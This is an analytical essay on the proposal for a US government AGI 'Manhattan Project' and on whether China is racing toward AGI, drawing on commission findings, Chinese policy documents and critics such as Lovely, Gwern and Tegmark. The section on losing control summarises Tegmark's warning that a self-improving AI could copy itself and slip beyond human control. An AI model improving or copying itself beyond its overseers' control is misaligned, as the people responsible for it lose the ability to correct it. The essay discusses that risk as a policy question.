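When the commission released its report, Jacob Helberg told Tong that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely replied the same day in Obsolete that the commission had published almost 800 pages without giving any evidence for this. He asked why, if Helberg had solid evidence, the report included none of it, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment.

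The technology chapter's findings support Lovely's argument. The USCC wrote that China was advancing rapidly in AI but having "mixed success" in the main areas of competition. The United States led in AI models and total computing power, and with its allies it led in advanced chips. The commission also described earlier Chinese crash programmes, including Project 596, which produced the country's first atomic bomb in 1964. These programmes show that Beijing can organise such an effort, but not that it had organised one for AGI.

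The chapter does support the weaker claim that China wants to lead the world in AI and has put a great deal of state money and effort into this. Helberg may have meant this. But a country could lead in factory robots, medical software and military drones without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything, which is what the commission proposed to build.

### The missile gap

Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American defence officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. By Lovely's figures, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when the Americans had dozens.

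The comparison fits in one respect, because people with an interest in the answer were again making confident statements about a rival without showing their evidence. An even closer precedent appears in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article critical of the race framing. It cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. An official came to regard the warning as a sales pitch.

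The comparison is weaker in other respects. Satellite photographs settled the missile argument in 1961 because missiles can be counted, but they can't settle Helberg's claim, which was about China's intentions. The commission also said that America was ahead, whereas the politicians of the 1950s said it was behind. So the missile gap is a good reason to ask for evidence of a Chinese race, but it doesn't show that the race is imaginary. Nor does a false alarm about a rival rule out a real contest later, since the Soviet Union had built more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970.

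### What the Chinese government has said it wants

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan for AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030, with a target of one trillion yuan for the size of the industry. Lovely pointed out that the target was only a little above what market forecasters already expected. He took it as a sign of ordinary industrial ambition, since AGI might make a whole economy grow many times faster. The plan is weak evidence of China's aims in 2024, because officials wrote it five years before ChatGPT, when hardly any government was thinking about AGI.

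China's later plans are better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI. According to Transformer, the "AI+ Initiative" of August 2025, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about the use of AI in industry, science and public services. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counted 52 mentions of AI in the five-year plan of March 2026, about five times as many as in the previous plan, and said the goal was to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030.

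The 2026 plan does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term in such documents is often translated as AGI, but it has a looser meaning, as Ngor Luong explained in a March 2026 paper for USCC. Luong had testified at the commission's February 2024 hearing and later joined its staff. Chinese officials use the term for AI with broad abilities, which they want to adapt to particular industries, and it does not imply a comparison with human intelligence. The promise is still some evidence of interest. The government also backs research on the subject, including at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute's head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a system must be able to act in the physical world.

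Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The one "Manhattan Project-like program" he found in China was for computer chips. The government was trying to build nearly all of the chip supply chain at home, and Chinese chips already had about 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025.

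This chip programme complicates the sceptical view. Luong left open whether China had chosen to concentrate on wide use of AI or American export controls had pushed it into doing so. If Chinese leaders prefer wide use, they will mostly use extra chips to put more AI in factories and hospitals, but if they chose it for lack of chips, they could turn to AGI once they had enough. Public documents can't settle which is true, although Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the party had thought about AI in the same practical way for about six years, which suggests that its leaders prefer wide use.

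### What Chinese companies want

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said that AGI is one of their goals, so Helberg's claim is partly true if "China" includes Chinese companies. Companies were also the ones pursuing AGI in the United States in 2024. Anyone who cites OpenAI's plans as evidence that America was racing should be willing to draw a similar conclusion about China from DeepSeek's.

Chinese companies are developing AI on a much smaller scale than American ones. Luong cited estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion of capital in AI in 2025, while China's large cloud companies invested less than $40 billion, though another estimate put the Chinese total at $98 billion. By her figures, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for its largest model that year. The Chinese state could close some of this gap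 by pooling the country's chips for a single project, but Transformer found no concerted move to do this.

The Chinese companies' ambition therefore gives the commission a reason to watch China closely. It is a much weaker reason to start a state programme in response, because those companies were short of chips and money, and American companies were already spending several times as much.

### Did Steve Hsu find that there was no race?

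In a comment on Lovely's article, the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern went further than Lovely had. "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project," Gwern wrote. "There is no race." Gwern relied on Steve Hsu, an American physicist and start-up founder who had just spent three weeks in China. As Gwern summarised Hsu's view, the Chinese had no interest in an AI arms race because of a "quiet confidence", which Gwern described as apathy. They would let the Americans take the risks, then copy the results and make them cheaply.

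Hsu's own account, on his podcast Manifold, was rather different. He used "quiet confidence" to mean a belief that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. The investors and technologists he met expected China to keep up. They thought it would complete the AI training it needed and would not "fall way behind in the race for AGI". He also described national plans to build data centres, make the chips for them, supply the power and "stay abreast" of developments in AI. Gwern applied Hsu's remark about "mafia" behaviour to Chinese science in general, but Hsu had been talking mainly about academic careers and very theoretical research, and he said the same problem was growing in the West.

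Hsu later clarified that China's government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, including in AGI, though he thought believers in a coming AI revolution were rarer in China and absent from the top of government. His account fits a country that aims to stay close behind the leader, which is less than Helberg claimed but more than Gwern allowed. The account is anecdotal, and Hsu kept much of what he had learned confidential.

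### The picture in late 2026

Two years after the report, Chinese AI was stronger but the government's aims looked much the same. VandeHei wrote in September 2026 that China was pursuing adoption and state control while America pursued superintelligence. Most experts he consulted put China's best models about half a year behind the American ones, though he warned that nobody has a reliable way to measure the gap. Chinese developers were still giving away powerful systems. In the state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Gu (2026), *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, praised the release of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone could download for free. The government would be unlikely to celebrate such a release if it thought these models were the way to a decisive weapon.

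American officials have increasingly described the threat in the same terms. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that China was distributing open-weight models as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. It also found that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training a system on a stronger system's answers. Chan thought that distillation could not explain everything, because Chinese laboratories had also made real innovations. To the extent that Chinese progress does depend on distillation, an American AGI programme would give Chinese companies a better model to learn from, unless the government kept the system closed.

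This openness may not last. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported in July that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Such controls would suggest that Chinese leaders had begun to treat the most advanced AI as a strategic asset, which would be better evidence for Helberg's view than anything the commission published in 2024.

### The case for acting first

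Michael Kuiken's case for the programme does not depend on Helberg's claim. He told a hearing on the report that being the first mover on AGI was critical (The Washington Times, 2024). If the Chinese government reached AGI first, he said, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage".

Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had warned his fellow commissioners to assume a Chinese surprise could come at any time. He said the country shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. Randall Schriver was also concerned about complacency and did not want Americans to be "asleep at the switch". In May 2025, Kuiken told an audience in Washington that Americans should assume China's best work was "behind the curtain", according to The Washington Times (2025).

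Anyone who makes this argument concedes Lovely's objection, because someone with evidence of a race wouldn't need to assume one. The argument is still serious, because if coming second to AGI would be a permanent disaster, even a modest chance of it could justify a large effort. Governments prepare for attacks that may never happen, and the scientists who urged Franklin Roosevelt to study the atomic bomb feared a German one but knew little about what Germany was doing.

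DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, shortly before the Axios interview, gave Kuiken's warning some support. It came close to the best American systems despite the export controls, which surprised many people in Washington. But DeepSeek is a company, and it published the model for anyone to use. The release showed that China could be closer behind than Americans thought, but it did not reveal a hidden state project or a Chinese lead.

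An argument from precaution also has to weigh the danger against the cost and likely effect of the remedy, and Kuiken's case is weak on this point. If Americans should always assume that China's best work is hidden, no evidence could show that they had done enough. The assumption supports better intelligence on Chinese data centres, or stronger protection against theft, at least as well as it supports a programme to build AGI. Those measures would be useful whether or not China was racing, and they would not speed up any race.

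The programme's size is another difficulty. Kuiken estimated that it would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, and even the higher figure is less than a tenth of what the four large American companies invested in 2025 alone. At that size, the programme would have added little to America's lead unless the priority in supply or the long contracts mattered far more than the money. Schriver replied that the government had a role even if the private sector led, and that it would have to change how it bought technology. That is a reasonable case for better procurement, but better procurement doesn't require a race to AGI.

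The claim of a permanent disadvantage also needs more support than Kuiken gave it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union caught up. AGI might be different, because a system that could do AI research might widen its owner's lead every month. But if China is about half a year behind, the first country to build AGI would have to gain a decisive advantage very quickly.

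### The danger of losing control

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, thought that winning would be as dangerous as losing. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, he called the proposal a "suicide race" (Tegmark, 2024). He reasoned that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself. Nobody knows how to control such a system or give it reliable goals, and a race would leave no time to find out. It would also give each side a reason to hand more decisions to its AI. He wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science and defence instead.

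Tegmark overstated parts of his case. He accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable, but its recommendation made no claim about control. He also wrote of a scientific consensus, although researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. But his main argument requires only that the risk be substantial, and the commission's failure to discuss that risk is hard to defend in a proposal of this size.

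Kuiken's preference for an American AGI over a Chinese one does not answer Tegmark's objection. A better reply for defenders is that American restraint would not stop China. Tegmark's warning applies whether or not China is racing, but his alternative is far easier to adopt if Helberg was wrong and China is not racing, because the United States could then slow down at much less risk. If China is racing, the United States could avoid the danger only through an agreement that both countries kept. Li reported that the two governments were preparing for a dialogue on AI, but saw this as a sign that their rivalry was changing rather than easing.

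### What the winner would do

Gwern also raised a question that does not depend on how one reads Hsu. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, and China, now knowing that AGI is possible, starts its own crash programme. "Then what?" Gwern asked. The American government could sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten military strikes, sell China access, or enjoy a year of fast growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern thought Washington would be unwilling to do the first two, and that the others would not secure a lasting lead.

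A defender could say that the aim of not being second is worth a lot even without a plan for dominance. Military planners often value a lead for what it denies the other side. This is fair, but it supports staying level with China or slightly ahead, which American companies were already doing.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had offered a fuller answer to Gwern's question a month before the report came out. Under his "entente strategy", as Transformer describes it, a group of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying rivals the chips to match it. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military. The plan requires the lead to last long enough for the offer to work, and China to accept being behind in the meantime.

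### How rivals might respond

China might well not accept it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI. All three took competition with China seriously. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement two months earlier telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

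Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, quotes their central objection, that such a project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance". A state that expected to fall permanently behind would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The three men proposed a strategy based on this incentive, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, each country refrains from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. They combined this with measures to keep dangerous AI from spreading and with continued economic competition.

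Kuiken dismissed similar fears in May 2025. He said some people in Washington always worried about setting off a nuclear arms race, but "there basically is one going on right now in the AI space". If he is right, a government programme would add less to the danger than critics suppose. Yet rivals may react differently to a declared national project than to companies competing for customers, particularly if its sponsors name it after a nuclear weapons programme.

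China's reaction to the chip controls is the best evidence on this point. Chan told Congress that American restrictions had "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". Beijing responded to that threat to its technology with a crash programme, and it could do the same for AGI, where it has not publicly started one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's alternative, deterrence through the threat of sabotage, also has problems. It works only if each side can tell how close the other is to AGI, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start the conflict that the threat was meant to prevent.

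### Apollo as the model

Chessen and Martell, who preferred Apollo as the model, accepted much more of the commission's case. They were willing to support a national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo, each of which cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, or roughly $100 billion today. That is far more than Kuiken had in mind. They objected to a secret, military effort with a single goal.

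They expected AGI to be a technology with many uses, like electricity, and thought it "dangerous and misguided" to treat it as a wonder weapon. On this view, the country that applies AI best will gain most, which is close to what Chinese planners appear to believe. Their programme would therefore pay for public education in AI, help for small businesses, safety research, new power plants and approaches to AGI that companies were neglecting. They also warned that a narrow race to build data centres and power stations would be a contest in what China does best, and that secrecy would damage public trust in AI, as they thought the link with weapons had damaged trust in nuclear power.

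Kuiken could answer that Apollo was also a race. The United States went to the moon largely to beat the Soviet Union, and a civilian agency with a peaceful mission would not necessarily reassure Beijing if it still aimed to reach AGI first. Chessen and Martell wanted to spread AI knowledge widely while protecting the most expensive models from theft, but a programme that published enough to win public trust could also help Chinese developers catch up.
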